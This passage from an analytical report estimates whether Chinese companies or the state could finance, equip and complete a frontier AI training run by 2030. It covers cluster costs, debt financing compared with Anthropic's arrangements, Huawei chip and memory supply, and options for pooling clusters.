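If the largest American run costs $6 billion to $13 billion, a Chinese run would be much smaller on either estimate. Sites already under construction could support an American run of that cost. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At today's price for Nvidia hardware, about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the machines would cost $118 billion, and a four-month run on all of them would cost almost $10 billion. These costs will be lower if chips keep getting cheaper, but so will everyone else's.

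If computing per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, $2 billion will buy almost as much computing in 2030 as $10 billion does in 2026. A Chinese developer that spent $2 billion on a run in 2030 would get a far more powerful model than the same money could produce today, but would still be well behind the frontier.

### Could anyone raise the money?

Chinese firms could clearly finance a $12 billion cluster by 2030. ByteDance's bank loan alone was more than twice that amount, and DeepSeek has raised about $23 billion in 2026. Investors' interest in DeepSeek grew very quickly. In July it was seeking at least 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in its second round, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. It eventually raised ten times as much.

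A $60 billion cluster would be harder to finance. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could together borrow an estimated $77 billion to $186 billion more, so any one of them would need to use most of its own borrowing capacity and a good part of its profits. An independent developer would need a kind of financing so far seen mainly in America.

Anthropic is the best example. In November 2025, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Anthropic did not borrow most of this itself. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys AI chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors, who can claim the chips if it stops paying.

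The chip company Broadcom, which profits from each sale, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion is not guaranteed and is repaid last, and investors wanted 8.5% for it. A similar arrangement paid for the buildings. Project companies at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the tenant defaulted.

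On the terms Anthropic got, neither Moonshot nor Zhipu could yet finance even a $1 billion run. Anthropic's debt came to about five and a half times its yearly revenue when it announced the plan. Moonshot and Zhipu each have recurring revenue of about $1 billion, so at the same ratio each could finance about $5.5 billion, including buildings. The cluster for a $1 billion run costs $12 billion before any buildings, so each company's revenue would have to more than double.

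They would also need a guarantor. Huawei, like Broadcom, is a supplier with more money than its customers, but it has little reason to take the risk while it can sell every chip it makes. A state telecom operator such as China Mobile, which owns shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot, is a more likely guarantor. DeepSeek could also put up much more of its own money. If it contributed half of what it has raised and lenders matched it, it could buy a $23 billion cluster and carry out a $1.9 billion run.

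### Could one company command it?

National AI spending of $193 billion doesn't necessarily mean that any one company can spend $60 billion on a single cluster. At the shares in the ByteDance example, a company would need a budget of $240 billion a year to build a $60 billion cluster. That is more than the whole country spends on the flat path, and 46% of the total on the fastest one. ByteDance accounts for roughly that share of Chinese spending in 2026, if it really spends $70 billion. So a $5 billion run by a single Chinese company would require national spending to grow very fast and ByteDance to keep its lead.

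A smaller run of $2 billion needs a $24 billion cluster and, at the same shares, a budget of $96 billion, slightly less than ByteDance has discussed for 2027. Tencent's likely capital expenditure in 2026, about $37 billion, would pay for a $9 billion cluster and a run of less than $800 million. To finance a $2 billion run, Tencent would have to spend two and a half times as much or put most of its chips and servers into one cluster.

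ByteDance can also move money between its businesses more freely than a company with public shareholders. 丁 reports that in March 2026 it agreed to sell its games studio Moonton to Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games Group for more than $6 billion, enough to pay for half of a $12 billion cluster. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has said the company should be willing to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals.

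### Would there be chips to buy?

At $40,000 for each Huawei chip and the equipment around it, a $24 billion cluster needs 600,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, so this cluster would take 40% of that year's production, and a $60 billion cluster would take all of it.

Huawei's production may not grow much for the next two years, because much of the high-bandwidth memory in its recent chips came from a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028. A $24 billion cluster, at 300,000 H100-equivalents, would need almost a third of that annual output, and buyers who want a cluster ready for 2030 would be ordering around 2028.

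By 2030 the shortage could be over, and China could have more chips than its companies could pay for. In an optimistic case, China makes 18 times as many memory wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. At the current price of about $40,000 each, those chips would cost $480 billion to $720 billion. If half of national spending went on chips, even the fastest path would provide only $259 billion.

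Prices would presumably fall. Huawei plans to quadruple each chip's performance by late 2028, and if the price per chip stayed the same, the whole output would cost $120 billion to $180 billion. Companies could afford all of it on the fastest path and most of it with 20% growth, but not on the flat path. Money could therefore become the tighter limit by the end of the decade, as Logan Wright of Rhodium expects, but only if Chinese memory makers do extremely well.

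Foreign chips could change this sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the US exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. About 1.9 million H200s would match a $60 billion cluster of Nvidia's newer chips.

A firm that has enough chips may still fail to complete a training run. Meituan trained LongCat on a cluster of more than 50,000 chips, probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar, which is among the largest known to have trained a model on Chinese hardware. Meituan says it finished the run without reverting to an earlier saved version of the model. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A $24 billion cluster would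 have about 12 times as many chips as LongCat's, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Lenders would therefore have reason to ask for a successful run at an intermediate size first.

### If the state pooled the clusters

The government could try to combine campuses that companies already own. Those at Horinger, Ulanqab and Wuhu may be about the same size. If each is worth $6.4 billion, a four-month run on all three would use up about $1.6 billion of their value. The state could rent them instead of buying them, which at twice the owners' cost would take about $3.2 billion (21 billion yuan), a third of the national AI fund. This is the cheapest way for China to reach a run of that size, though the three sites together would have about a sixth of the computing power of America's largest data centre, Colossus 2.

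Distance is the main technical problem. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a state network that has linked computing centres in 40 cities since December 2025 and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor, and the percentage means little without knowing whether it was measured on one large run or many separate jobs. Even inside a single building, the bandwidth available to each Nvidia chip drops by a factor of nine when data leaves the rack.

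The sites would also need compatible chips. Cunningham points out that processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers use different software, connections and number formats, and finds little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several brands. Developers could avoid this problem with a less ambitious kind of pooling, in which they run experiments and serve customers on the other brands and keep the large Huawei clusters free for the main run.

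Alternatively, the state could pool money for a new cluster. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each gave a quarter of their 2026 capital expenditure, they would have $24 billion to $34 billion, depending on ByteDance's true budget. That would be enough for a run of $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion. The four independent developers could reach about the same level with half of what they have raised this year. But these companies compete with one another, and each would want the resulting model. Liang expects the number of serious Chinese developers to shrink to three or four anyway, as the others discover how little profit there is. That would concentrate the money without a government order, though perhaps not by 2030.

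The state might achieve more by deciding who gets the chips. The 200,000 Huawei chips that Liang wants for a frontier model are 13% of what Huawei will make in 2026, so the government could order Huawei to supply them within months. DeepSeek can already afford them. Huawei's other customers would have to wait, including the telecom operators and the hyperscalers, which need the chips to serve paying users.
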